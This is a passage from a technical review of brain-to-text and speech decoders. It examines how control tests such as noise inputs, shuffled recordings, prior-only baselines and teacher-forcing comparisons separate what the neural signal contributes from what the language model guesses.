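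If the score collapses, we can conclude much less. As Yang and colleagues point out, noise may be unlike anything in the decoder's training data, so the decoder could fail just because the input is unfamiliar. A network can produce confident but meaningless outputs from unfamiliar input, which then lead the language model to the wrong words. This probably explains why the error rate in the table was 97.1% with noise but 73.8% with the language model alone.

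Noise is therefore a weak baseline. A decoder with 80% errors would score 17 points better than noise and still do worse than using no recording at all. Jayalath and Parker Jones found such a case when they tested an earlier decoder design on the same sentences. With the same language model and five recordings per word, it got 79.4% of words wrong. A comparison with noise alone would probably have suggested that the brain signal was helping.

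Researchers can deal with the unfamiliarity by training a second decoder on artificial signals from the start. Jayalath and Parker Jones did this for the earlier design. Their artificial signal contained no brain activity and kept only the cue they suspected, the overlap between the recording windows of neighbouring words. On a test with 50 words, the second decoder scored 22.0%, against 22.3% for real recordings, because the overlap revealed how long each word lasted. Without the overlap, the score on artificial signals fell to 5.8%.

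### Real recordings with the wrong sentences

Shuffling keeps the recordings but pairs them with the wrong sentences. The input still has the rhythms, artefacts and sensor quirks of a real recording from the same person, so unfamiliar input can't explain a lower score. This makes shuffling a stricter test than noise. In the table, the error rate was 88.3% with shuffling and 97.1% with noise.

The 88.3% from shuffled recordings is worse than the language model alone. The decoder gave the shuffled recordings the same weight as real ones, which pushed it towards the wrong words. A decoder can therefore beat a shuffled control, which shows that its output depends on the recording, without beating the language model alone, which would show that the recording makes the output more accurate.

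Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, used a design similar to the one with different pictures. They gave a language model the beginning of a passage and an fMRI recording of someone hearing or reading the next few words. In the control condition, the model got the same beginning with a recording from a different passage. In one example, the subject heard "the proverbial deer in headlights" after "I'm just standing there like". The model wrote "a deer in the headlights" with the matching recording and "an idiot" with a mismatched one.

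The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. On the dataset with the most recordings per person, the decoder's BLEU-1 score, which measures how many words the output shares with the true text, was 0.190 with the right recordings and 0.167, or 88% as high, with the wrong ones. Human judges comparing pairs of outputs preferred the one from the right recording 48.4% of the time and the other 39.2% of the time, and could not choose in the remaining cases.

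The result of a single random shuffle depends partly on chance, so researchers should repeat the shuffle. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) averages the results of ten random reassignments for each subject, then tests whether real recordings do better across subjects. Shuffling can also test one part of a decoder. One control in *HDND* shuffles the features from an intermediate stage but leaves the final prediction correctly paired, to test whether that stage contributes anything specific to the sample.

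If a decoder turns the signal into keywords and a language model writes the sentence, researchers can swap the keywords instead of the recording. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) compares random keywords, keywords decoded from EEG and the correct keywords, all with the same language model. The sentences written from the correct keywords show how good the output could be if the decoding were perfect. Random keywords are a less strict control than a shuffled recording, because they may not fit together as the keywords of a real sentence would.

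A shuffle can also overstate how much a decoder depends on brain activity. Suppose a decoder ignores brain activity and uses only the length of the recording, which is longer for longer sentences. If researchers swap recordings of different lengths, the score falls and the decoder appears to depend on the brain. They can avoid this by swapping only recordings with the same length and word timing. Eye and muscle signals are harder to rule out because they occur at the same time as the brain activity and move with it in every swap. Researchers have to record the eyes and muscles too, and test how well those signals predict the words on their own.

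### Sentences the decoder has not seen

A decoder may recognise a sentence from training instead of decoding it. To prevent this, researchers split the data so that no test sentence appears in the training set. Testing on a new person is not enough, because volunteers often read or hear the same sentences. Zhang and colleagues put all recordings of the same stretch of speech on the same side of the split, regardless of who heard it. They also made all recordings the same length. With both precautions, the score on noise fell from 66.3% to near chance.

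If no test sentence appears in the brain recordings used for training, the decoder can't have memorized the test sentences from those recordings, but they may still be familiar in other ways. They may share topics and phrases with the training sentences. The audiobook's text may also have been in the large language model's own training data. Prior-only decoding, which runs the language model without brain data, can reveal this kind of familiarity because the model will then predict the passage unusually well.

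### Scoring an earlier stage

The phoneme error rate and the "brain recordings alone" row in the table both measure output before the language model changes it. In that row, the decoder got about a quarter of the words right. Guessing at random among 92 words would get about 1% right, and the language model cannot account for the difference.

A score taken before the language model acts may still partly reflect other parts of the decoder, because the network may favour common words and its vocabulary limits the options. Such a score also does not show whether the prior later overrode the evidence, as it did with "wire". Some decoders produce no scorable words before the language model. Ye and colleagues, for example, feed features of the brain signal directly into the language model, so the shuffled comparison is more useful for their design.

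### Items the decoder could not guess

A correct answer is stronger evidence of the subject's contribution if the decoder was unlikely to produce it on its own. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of the right recording over a wrong one grew as the true continuation became less probable under the language model. The correlation was weak (0.08 to 0.15 across three datasets), so the brain signal did not reliably help when the language model predicted poorly.

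The experimenter has to control what the decoder could know. Supporters of facilitated communication cited messages containing facts that the facilitator supposedly did not know, but nobody had verified this under controlled conditions. In a pilot test by Saloviita and colleagues, all the children who typed with help gave their mother's name correctly, but none could give their own birthday. Choosing the test item at random just before the trial is safer than relying on a facilitator's memory of what she knew.

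Researchers can also make guessing harder by testing whether a decoder's output identifies the true sentence among several options. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of three EEG decoders in which the one whose output had the highest word overlap with the true sentence identified it among 24 options only 4.17% of the time, which is the chance rate. The wrong options must be similar to the true sentence. If the true sentence is about food and the others are about sport, a decoder can succeed by detecting the topic alone.

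Tests with unguessable items are also limited, because the items are by design unlike ordinary conversation. A decoder that succeeds with random words may still rely on its prior for everyday requests. A decoder that fails with random words may still use a real signal in conversation, since a weak signal might be enough to choose between two likely sentences but not to produce an unlikely one.

### Changing the subject's state

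All the tests so far change the decoder, its input or the test material. The most direct way to measure how much the output depends on the signal is to change the subject's state and keep everything else the same. The facilitated communication experiments did this by changing the picture shown to the typist, and the typed answers did not change to match.

To test a speech decoder, a researcher could ask the subject to try to say "wire" and "water" in random order, in the same conversation and with the same settings. The decoder's prior would be identical in every trial, so any consistent difference in the output would have to come from the recording. Ordinary experiments with sentences on a screen also vary what the subject tries to say, but those sentences differ in length, topic and probability at the same time.

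A matched pair shows that the decoder's output depends on the recorded signal only for those two words, and the recording may include muscle activity that differs between them. The test is weaker for imagined speech, where the researcher has to trust the subject to imagine the requested word, and it can't be used for unprompted thoughts. It is easiest with AI models, because researchers can edit their input directly.

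### From an average score to one sentence

A score must be reliably above chance before anyone can interpret it. In 40 trials with two options, someone guessing by coin toss gets at least 24 right (60%) about 13% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against counting any score above theoretical chance as a success in a small experiment.

Even a reliable score is an average, so decoders that work very differently can have the same score. Suppose a decoder chooses among ten sentences and gets 150 of 600 trials right, or 25%, when chance is 10%. The signal might have identified the sentence perfectly in 100 trials and been useless in the other 500, of which the decoder guessed 50 correctly. A third of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses to which the subject contributed nothing. Alternatively, the signal might have narrowed the options to four, including the correct one,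 in every trial, and the decoder then guessed among them. Every correct answer would then depend on both the subject and luck. We can't tell from the 25% score which of these happened, or how much the subject contributed to any particular answer.

A single output is evidence that the subject meant it only if the decoder is more likely to print it when the subject meant it than when the subject did not. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) defines the strength of evidence as the ratio of two such probabilities. The paper gives an example from image reconstruction. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic but so do 90% of spurious ones, the ratio is 1.06 and realism is almost worthless as evidence. If a genuine reconstruction lets someone pick the right image out of 100 in 90% of cases, and a spurious one does so in 1%, the ratio is 90.

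The ratio can vary widely from word to word within one decoder. The decoder that prints "water" whether the subject attempts "wire" or "water" has a ratio of 1 for that choice. If the same decoder prints "blanket" in 60% of the cases where the subject attempts "blanket" and in 0.1% of other cases, its ratio for "blanket" is 600. An average over all words would hide this difference.

To estimate the second probability for a sentence, researchers could keep the context the same, substitute recordings from many other sentences, and count how often the decoder still prints the original sentence. The substitutes must go through the same selection as the real outputs. If a wrong recording produces a convincing match one time in 50, a researcher who tries 35 wrong recordings and displays the best result has about an even chance of finding one. The sample also has to be large, because a sentence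 that never appears in 300 substitutions could still have a true rate of about 1%.

A decoded sentence that rarely appears with other recordings may still contain words that the language model supplied. For example, "I can't swallow" might never appear with them because "swallow" came from the subject, even if the language model supplied "can't". To find out, researchers would need to record the same person attempting "I can swallow" and see whether the decoder still outputs "can't".

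## What the language model adds in implanted speech decoders

Metzger and colleagues repeatedly ran the same brain recordings through their spelling system, leaving out different parts of the system each time. Their participant, a man in his thirties, had lost his speech to a brainstem stroke and had a sheet of 128 electrodes on his cortex. To spell a sentence, he silently tried to say a code word for each letter ("alpha" for A), one every 2.5 seconds. He then tried to squeeze his right hand to show that he had finished.

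A neural network turned each 2.5-second stretch of recording into probabilities for the 26 letters and the hand squeeze. The search inserted the spaces, discarded any sentence with a word outside a 1,152-word vocabulary, and ranked the rest with an n-gram model of three-word sequences. After the squeeze, a more powerful language model, DistilGPT-2, rescored the remaining sentences.

The man copied 75 sentences from a screen, twice each. The complete system got a median of 6.13% of characters and 10.53% of words wrong. When the researchers took only the network's most likely letter in each window, the median errors were 35.1% for characters and 100% for words. Adding only the vocabulary removed some of these errors but produced sentences such as "Do no tooth at again" when the man had been spelling "Do not do that again". When the researchers replaced the network's letter probabilities with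 random ones and changed nothing else, both error rates were far higher than the complete system's.

Character error is more informative here than the word error of 100%, which makes the network look worse than it was. The network got about 65% of letters right, while a random guess would get about 4%. But it outputs no spaces, and even with spaces, a five-letter word would be entirely right only 12% of the time if each letter had a 65% chance of being right.

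The later stages removed about five-sixths of the wrong characters, but that doesn't mean they supplied five-sixths of the text. As a rough estimate, if all letters are equally likely and the network's mistakes are spread evenly over the other 25, a network that is right 65% of the time provides about 2.1 bits of information per letter, or 10.7 bits for a five-letter word. Picking one word out of 1,152 equally likely ones takes 10.2 bits. So the signal carried roughly enough information to identify a five-letter word once the vocabulary was limited to those 1,152 words. The margin was small, so when the network misread more letters than usual, the choice of word depended on the language model.

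Metzger and colleagues also simulated larger vocabularies. Picking one word from 9,170 takes 13.2 bits, yet the median character error rate rose only to 8.23%, which was not a significant change. Because the signal was the same, the language model probably determined more of the word choices.

The test with random letters shows that the vocabulary and language models could not produce the right sentences by themselves. Like other tests with noise, it doesn't show how well they would do without a signal. A prior-only baseline would measure that by making all letters equally likely in every window and having the language model output its most probable sentence of that length. The network's 65% is better evidence that the signal mattered, because no language model was used to decode those letters.

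The way the researchers trained the network complicates even that figure. Besides recordings of single code words, they used sentences from earlier spelling sessions, but only those that the complete system had decoded without errors. The language model therefore influenced which examples the network learned from.

### From 50 words to 125,000

The same man had taken part in an earlier study with a much smaller vocabulary, *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses, Metzger and colleagues, 2021). He has anarthria, the loss of the ability to articulate speech, and he tried to say whole words aloud from a list of 50. A network classified each attempt as one of those words, and a language model trained on sentences made only from them helped choose the sequence.

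The median word error rate was 60.5% without the language model and 25.6% with it. Moses and colleagues also scored sentences that the language model had generated at random, which had a word error rate of 92.1%. Compared with getting every word wrong, the network with its vocabulary alone reduces the error rate by 39.5 points, the language model alone by 7.9, and the two together by 74.4. As in the MEG experiment by Jayalath and Parker Jones, a large share of the reduction (here 27 points) appears only when both are present. The 7.9 points may underestimate the language model's contribution, because a randomly generated sentence is usually a worse guess than the model's most probable one.

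When the man attempted isolated words, with no sentence for a language model to work on, the network identified 47.1% of them, compared with 2% expected by chance. A preference for likely sentences could not have produced that result, though it does depend on the short list of possible words.

The next table sets these two studies beside the later ones. The first two rows give medians over blocks of sentences.

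| Study | Vocabulary | Error before the language model | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moses and colleagues, 2021 | 50 | 60.5% of words | 25.6% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2022 | 1,152 | 35.1% of letters | 10.5% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 50 | 21.4% of phonemes | 9.1% |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 | 19.7% of phonemes | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 50 | Shown only in a chart | 0.44% |
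| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 125,000 | Shown only in a chart | 2.5% |

The 50-word rows are the easiest to compare because all three studies used the same word list. Word error fell from 25.6% to 9.1% to 0.44% although the vocabulary stayed the same, so most of that fall probably came from better reading of the signal. The two later studies used electrodes inserted into the cortex instead of laid on it. But they also had different participants, both of whom had ALS and could still move their mouths to some extent, and the networks and language models differed across the studies.

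With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the word error rate fell within a year from 23.8% in Willett and colleagues' study to 2.5% in Card and colleagues' study. Card and colleagues list several possible reasons, including twice as many electrodes in the speech areas, a better language model and a participant who spoke half as fast (32 words a minute, compared with 62). Willett and colleagues had found that doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate by about 43%, and that a better language model cut it from 23.8% to 17.4%. Together, these two changes would bring the error rate down to about 10%. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the slower speech, the training methods and the differences between the two people account for the remaining fourfold reduction.

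In long-term home use, the same man's decoder has since improved further, to over 99% of words for prompted sentences.

### When phoneme error and word error disagree

Comparing the phoneme and word error rates can help show where an improvement came from. Willett and colleagues got their 17.4% word error rate by reprocessing old recordings, so the phoneme error rate stayed at 19.7% and the whole gain came from the language model. They also found that using both electrode arrays in the speech area, instead of one, cut the word error rate from 32% to 21%, and that gain came from the signal.

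*Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) reports a phoneme error of 14.3% on recordings from the same participant. The system that won the public competition on these recordings had a slightly higher phoneme error, 15.3%, but its word error was only 5.77%, compared with 25.6% for the newer decoder, or 19.4% after rescoring. The two systems were tested on different sentences, but a gap this large at nearly equal phoneme error must come mostly from the steps after phoneme decoding. The winning system used much heavier language modelling and combined ten networks.

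The network that Olak and colleagues built may also have learned more English than most, because it predicts each phoneme from both the recording and the phonemes it has already produced. A more conventional network with the same first stages got 17.4% of phonemes wrong, and some of the improvement over it could come from predicting English better rather than decoding the brain recording better.

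A system with a lower phoneme error can also have a higher word error. One team in the competition described in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* added a different type of network in front of the standard one and reached a phoneme error of about 15%, but the finished sentences were worse than the standard system's. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a network for too long. Its phoneme error on recordings from Card and colleagues' participant fell from 6.9% to 6.2%, while its word error rose from 6.8% to 8.0%.

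The reason is that the phoneme error depends only on the phoneme the network rates most likely at each point, while the search uses all of the network's probabilities. Suppose the subject attempts the P in "happy" and two networks rate B most likely. One gives B 55% and P 40%, and the other gives B 99% and P 0.1%. Each makes one phoneme error, but the language model needs to favour "happy" by only 1.4 to 1 to correct the first network, and by 990 to 1 to correct the second. Feng and colleagues found that their overtrained network produced overconfident probabilities.

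### How large language models entered

Engineers first used large language models to rescore candidate sentences found by a search with an n-gram model. The gain is moderate. In *Brain2Speech-Net*, Chandra, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on recordings from Willett and colleagues' participant. Their decoder got 19.7% of words wrong with a 5-gram model (one that scores sequences of five words) and 17.2% after a large language model reranked its 100 best candidates. Rescoring can only choose among sentences the search has already found, so the signal still limits what can appear.

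Teams then added merging, in which a large language model writes one final sentence from the candidates of several networks. The competition's organisers say this change produced the largest gain. The winning system had a word error rate of about 8.09% with one network and 5.77% after merging the output of ten. Another team merged two decoders, with error rates of 8.89% and 9.16%, by having a chat model choose between their sentences, which lowered the error rate to 8.26%.

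The team that introduced the method of merging candidates with a language model reported that its model could write sentences that none of the decoders had proposed. Before the team trained the model for the task, its unwanted introductions and invented text were the largest source of errors, and in some cases made the result worse than a single decoder's. The winning team gave its model the decoded phonemes as well as the candidate sentences, so that it could use something closer to the original evidence.

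Training the merging model also made a large difference. With only a few examples in its prompt, the winning team's model reached 7.29%, and with training it reached 5.77%. According to *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024), which describes the method, this training teaches the model the phoneme networks' common mistakes. If they often output B for P, for example, it can learn to give less weight to a B. This knowledge about the decoder is useful, but the model may also overrule a B on which all ten networks agree, including when the subject did attempt a B.

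The third approach trains the network and the language model as a single system. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) converted the network's internal numbers into the form a language model uses to represent words, and trained the two to write the sentence. During training, they gave the model the correct preceding words as it predicted each next word (teacher forcing), but in the tests it had only the recording and a fixed instruction.

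With several versions merged, this design reached a word error rate of 10.22% on the competition's sentences, compared with 24.69% for an earlier system of the same kind. But when Zhang and colleagues instead connected their network to the usual n-gram model and rescoring stage, again merging several versions, the error rate was only 5.10%. The conventional design also makes it easier to tell where the words came from, because engineers can score the phonemes separately or set the language model's weight to zero. A system trained as one piece has no such weight, so the most practical test is to give it a recording that belongs to a different sentence.

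### Better reading or better guessing

Researchers disagree about the main source of recent progress. Chandra and colleagues write that much of the improvement on the public recordings has come from language modelling rather than from extracting more of the neural signal. Feng and colleagues argue that the largest gain comes from the network that reads the signal.

The competition results support either view, depending on the system. The standard decoder had a word error rate of about 9.8%. The winning team's network reduced this to 8.1%, and merging reduced it to 5.8%, so the network accounts for about 40% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues started from the same error rate and reached 6.35% with a better network, then 5.10% with merging, so their network accounts for about 73% of the gain.

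These shares probably understate the network's contribution, because merging doesn't rely only on knowledge of language. Ten networks make partly different mistakes on the same recording, and comparing their answers can recover information that any one of them missed. Metzger and colleagues averaged the letter probabilities of ten networks for this reason, before applying a language model. Comparing such averaging with a large language model's merge of the same ten networks' outputs would show how much of the gain depends on knowledge of English.

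Feng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing three networks and several language models on recordings from the participant in Card and colleagues' study. The table gives word error rates. GRU is the older type of network that most earlier speech decoders used, a transformer is the type behind large language models, and BEST is Feng and colleagues' own design.

| Network | No n-gram model | "Mismatched" 5-gram | Standard 5-gram |
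| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 10.93% | 9.26% | 5.41% |
| Transformer | 10.52% | 8.75% | 3.81% |
| BEST | 6.81% | 6.24% | 2.57% |

BEST is ahead in every column, so its lead doesn't depend on the n-gram model. But the figures don't show that the network matters more than the n-gram model. Replacing the GRU with BEST removes 38% of the errors in the first column, while giving the GRU the standard 5-gram removes 50%. The first column also involves a language model, because all three networks pass their output to the part of Whisper that works as one. Whisper is a speech recognition program trained to transcribe a huge collection of recorded speech.

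The "mismatched" column may matter most for everyday use. The mismatched model reduced the errors by only 8% to 17%, while the standard one reduced them by 50% to 64%. The label suggests that the mismatched model's training text resembled the test sentences less than the standard model's did. If so, most of the n-gram model's benefit depends on that resemblance, and a decoder could lose much of it when users talk about their own lives.

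The public competition may have a similar problem. Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, point out that its sentences come from Switchboard, a published collection of telephone conversations. The training data of large language models may include these conversations, in which case the competition overstates how much the models would help with new conversations.

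Feghhi and colleagues therefore worked on the network and kept a simple n-gram model. During training, they hid more than half of each recording from the network, in many short stretches, which cut the word error rate from 15.25% to 12.27%. The improvement may come entirely from reading the signal better, but the method could also teach the network more about English, because it can identify the phonemes in a hidden stretch only from the surrounding ones.

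The pretraining that Zhang and colleagues used is less open to this doubt. Their network first learned to fill in missing pieces of neural recordings, without any text. The recordings included 98 hours from people and 269 hours from monkeys making movements. This pretraining made the network better at decoding speech after the usual training on sentences. The monkeys' recordings can't have taught it any English, though the human recordings helped more.

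Knowledge of English can also enter the network after training. Neural signals change from day to day, and at home nobody supplies the true sentences for recalibration. In the method that Feghhi and colleagues tested, the decoder trains the network's first layer to produce the language model's corrected sentence from the recording. This works well when the sentence is right. But if the subject attempts "wire" and the language model changes it to "water", the network becomes slightly more likely to read the signal for "wire" as "water". After many such errors, the network's output would still reflect some of the language model's preferences in a test with the language model switched off.

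### Speaking without text

A decoder can also turn brain activity into sound without writing a sentence first. Two papers from 2025 describe such decoders for implanted electrodes: *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, by Wairagkar and colleagues, and *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, by Littlejohn and colleagues. These systems avoid the delay of waiting for a language model. They can also use information that text leaves out, such as prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Wairagkar and colleagues found information about prosody in the recordings.

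Comparing accuracy with and without a language model gives another indication of how much the model contributes. Chandra and colleagues built a system that converts recordings to speech through phonemes, without choosing words, and compared it with two that first produced text and then converted it to speech. All three used the same network design to read the signal. A speech recognition program transcribed the speech and got 47.2% of the words wrong for the direct system, 22.9% for the system with a 5-gram model and 20.6% for the one that also used a large language model.

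The language model accounts for only part of the difference, because the direct system also had to learn to produce sound from less than six hours of data. On sentences from its training set, its word error rate was 6.8%, close to the 5.9% of the system with the 5-gram model. It could therefore produce the right words but had trouble with sentences it had not seen.

Removing the text doesn't remove the prior either. The direct system generates its voice with a program trained on ordinary speech, which makes any output more speech-like. The listener then adds another prior. The 47.2% figure depends partly on the recognition program, which has learned which sentences are likely, and a person who hears "habby" will probably understand "happy". But an uncertain sound can still reach the listener as an unclear one, whereas a text decoder prints a clear word even when the evidence for it is weak.

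### Inner speech

For inner speech, the words may come from the experimenter, a task or the subject alone. Kunz and colleagues collected most of their data for decoding sentences by showing a sentence on a screen and having the participant imagine saying it. Zhang and colleagues used 500 such sentences from one participant and 712 from another, with a vocabulary of 50 words. Pretraining on other recordings lowered the word error by 39% to 45%, more than it did for attempted speech, because there were so few examples of inner speech to learn from.

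Nobody can observe whether a participant imagined the sentence as asked. If the decoder does much better than its prior-only baseline, a correct output is evidence that the participant did, because a decoder can't recover a particular sentence from brain activity that contains no trace of it. An incorrect output is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have failed or the participant may have been thinking about something else.

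The baseline matters more here than in a test with 125,000 words, because a language model can learn what usually comes next when there are only 50 words and a limited set of sentences. The comparison between networks with and without pretraining suggests a real signal, since the pretraining supplied no sentences, but a test with recordings swapped between sentences would measure that signal directly.

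Kunz and colleagues also used tasks in which the participant had to come up with the words, such as silently counting shapes on a screen. The researchers knew the right answer without displaying it, so they could check the decoder, but only on the few words the task required. They could not check it on free thoughts, such as the favourite film quotation, because these have no known answer.

If someone wanted to publish a decoded free thought, asking the participant afterwards whether it was right would be a less reliable check than it seems. A person may remember the wording of a passing thought only vaguely, and a fluent sentence on a screen could easily replace that memory. Asking for a written account before showing the output would avoid this.

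Decoding inner speech with a network trained on attempted speech can also obscure the difference between the two. Kunz and colleagues found a signal that distinguishes them, but in the system that Zhang and colleagues built, the internal representations of attempted and imagined words are much more similar than the original recordings are. This similarity helps transfer what the network learned from one to the other, and it arises partly because the network was trained to produce the same text from both. A device that should print only what its user is trying to say would therefore need to check for the distinguishing signal before the network removes some of the difference.

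### What the user's agreement proves

In free conversation, the main evidence that a decoded sentence is right is the user's own report. In the study by Metzger and colleagues, the man answered questions in his own words or spelled whatever he liked, in 28 trials. After each block, the researchers reminded him of the questions and the decoded sentences. He nodded if a sentence was exactly what he had intended, and otherwise typed the intended one on his usual head-controlled device. By this measure, the median word error rate was 16.7%, compared with 10.5% for copied sentences.

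The participant in the study by Card and colleagues rated each sentence by using an eye tracker to press on-screen buttons. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* (Jones and Hill, 2026) reports that he rated 52.9% of 21,829 sentences correct, 32.3% mostly correct and 14.8% incorrect. These figures exclude 868 sentences that he did not rate within 30 seconds.

Both men answered in a way that the speech decoder didn't control. This is a crucial difference from facilitated communication, in which the facilitator's hand also guided any answer to the question "Did you mean that?" A speech decoder would have the same flaw if its user could confirm a sentence only by trying to say "yes", because the language model might assign "yes" a high probability.

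The man in the spelling study gave stronger evidence when he corrected a decoded sentence than when he accepted one. When he typed a different sentence, he supplied the correct text himself, and the researchers could count each error against it. When he nodded, he reported only that he saw no difference between the sentence on the screen and the one he remembered intending.

He might miss a difference because he read quickly or because his memory adjusted to the text in front of him. He may also have decided that the sentence was close enough, since typing a replacement took him much longer than nodding. A language model makes him more likely to approve a wrong sentence, because the errors it leaves are usually fluent, unlike "Do no tooth at again".

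How much this matters depends on how often the user accepts a near miss. Suppose that out of 100 decoded sentences, 55 are exact, 30 are near misses and 15 are plainly wrong, roughly as in the ratings above. If the user accepts all the exact sentences, one in five near misses and none of the plainly wrong ones, 6 of the 61 accepted sentences (10%) contain an error. If the user accepts only one in twenty near misses, the error rate falls to about 3%.

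The evidence suggests that the man in the study by Card and colleagues was strict in rating the decoded sentences. In the one session in which the researchers checked every sentence with him, the word error rate was 2.5% and the sentences averaged 20 words. If errors were independent, about 60% of such sentences would be free of errors at that rate, and about 46% would be at the 3.7% rate measured over 925 sentences. He marked 52.9% of sentences as correct, which is between the two estimates. A user who let many near misses through would have marked more. His ratings in the later home study were strict too.

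The 925 sentences exclude 264 whose intended wording the researchers could not establish. The excluded sentences may have had more errors, because a badly garbled sentence is harder to reconstruct than a nearly perfect one. If they were of similar length and had a word error rate of 30%, the overall rate would be 9.5% instead of 3.7%. The fully checked session showed no sign of so large a difference, but it contained only 43 sentences.

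The "mostly correct" button lets a user who is satisfied with a flawed sentence pass it on and still report that something is wrong with it. If the only options were "yes" and "no", he would have to press "yes", and the flaw would go unrecorded.

To measure how often a user accepts near misses, researchers could show him a sentence to memorise, hide it, let him try to say it, and then sometimes display a version with one word changed to a plausible alternative. The share of altered sentences he accepts would show how far to trust his agreement when nobody else knows what he meant. That share would probably vary between users and with fatigue.

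## Decoding from outside the skull, and output that survives without the brain signal

Implanted electrodes pick up enough signal for a network to identify most letters or phonemes correctly without a language model. Recordings from outside the head are much weaker. *EEGHyena2* (2026), which describes an EEG system for decoding what people read, includes one reader's voltages during single words. They fluctuated by about 10 microvolts in either direction, while the average response to a word was about 1 microvolt. In ordinary reading, a decoder has only one recording of each word. Shrinking the fluctuations to the size of the response would require averaging about 100 recordings, because averaging reduces random fluctuations by a factor of the square root of the number of recordings.

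With so little signal, the prior can do nearly all the work. A common way of scoring these decoders concealed this.

### Giving the generator the true words

Suppose a volunteer in an EEG cap reads "The soup was cold but the bread was fresh", and a text generator has to reproduce the sentence. In normal use, the generator writes one word at a time and continues from its own output. If the EEG carries no information about the sentence, the generator may start with "He was" and continue with a description of a man, which will share few words with the original.

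Under teacher forcing, the evaluator gives the generator the true preceding words at every step. From a knowledge of English alone, the generator can guess "was" after "The soup", "the" after "but", and "was" after "the bread", which makes three correct words out of nine. A wrong guess does little harm, because the evaluator replaces it with the true word before the next step. The generator also gets the length of the sentence without having to predict it.

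Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a generator, but a person who needs a decoder can't supply the right words in advance.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, measured how much this practice inflated scores. They used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-movement recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They started with Wang and Ji's 2022 design, which turns the EEG for each word into 840 numbers and feeds these to BART, a pretrained text generator. They also tried two other generators, Pegasus and T5. They trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. No test sentence appeared in training.

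The table gives BLEU-1 scores (word overlap with the true sentence) as percentages. "TF" marks the scores with teacher forcing.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART, TF | Pegasus, TF | T5, TF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 39.3 | 38.2 | 43.5 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 8.6 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 |
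| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 43.6 |

Teacher forcing multiplied the scores by 2.6 to 4.5, and EEG made almost no difference to any of them. EEG showed a hint of an advantage only for T5 without teacher forcing, where it scored about one point higher than noise. With a second combination of reading tasks, T5 trained and tested on EEG scored only half a point higher than T5 trained and tested on noise. None of the scores come with a measure of how much they vary between training runs, so gaps this small could be chance.

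The versions trained on noise are the most informative because noise was a familiar input for them. They could learn only which words and sentences were common in the training text, so their scores serve as a prior-only baseline, which the versions trained on EEG did not clearly beat.

In one example, a participant read a review with the words "not a particularly good film". With teacher forcing, the EEG and noise versions of BART produced the same garbled string, which included "a a bad good movie". Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise version produced a sentence about a man's degree from the University of Virginia. Both sentences were fluent but unrelated to the film. Many outputs began with "He was", probably because many of the Wikipedia sentences are biographical.

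These tests show that three generators did not use one particular summary of the EEG, but EEG may still contain information about language. Even a decoder that scored better on ZuCo's EEG than on noise would need a further check. *EEGHyena2* found that ZuCo's EEG identifies the reader and the reading task well but single words poorly. One of the tasks uses only film reviews, so a decoder could beat noise by recognising that task and favouring words such as "film" and "drama", without decoding any word.

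### Repeating the same sentences

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' results on ZuCo when given EEG and when given noise, and found no statistically detectable difference. It attributes this to the data. A person's EEG changes from day to day as attention drifts and electrodes shift, and ZuCo's readers do not reread the same sentences in different sessions. A model therefore has little chance to learn which part of the signal relates to the sentence.

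COFETT, a new collection, contains recordings from two people over eight days, made with 128 electrodes. In each trial, the participant read a Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it. Sentences in the first half of the experiment appeared four times each, and those in the second half appeared 16 times each.

The benchmark also replaces the usual text scores. A network converts the EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and the score is the correlation between this embedding and that of the true sentence. The best model scored 0.171 on EEG and 0.065 on noise. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, keeping the total recording time the same, its EEG score fell to 0.070, barely above its score on noise.

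The text itself did not improve. With the repetitions included, the same model had a BLEU-1 score of 16.2% on EEG and 16.0% on noise. The recordings seem to contain some information about the sentence, but too little to help a generator write better sentences.

This result depended on repeated recordings of the same sentences, which limits what it means. To analyse how much data the method needs, the researchers trained on earlier recordings of each sentence and tested on the last two. Adding other sentences to the training data did not improve the results further. The network may therefore be recognising sentences from its training data, which could suit a device with a fixed list of phrases but would not let anyone say something new.

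Comparing the recordings directly indicates how faint the signal is. On one measure of similarity, two recordings from the same person on different days scored 18.3% if the sentence was the same and 17.7% if it was different. Two recordings made close together in time scored 21.7% and 21.5%, respectively. Timing affected similarity far more than the sentence did. Between different people, recordings of the same sentence were slightly less alike than recordings of different ones.

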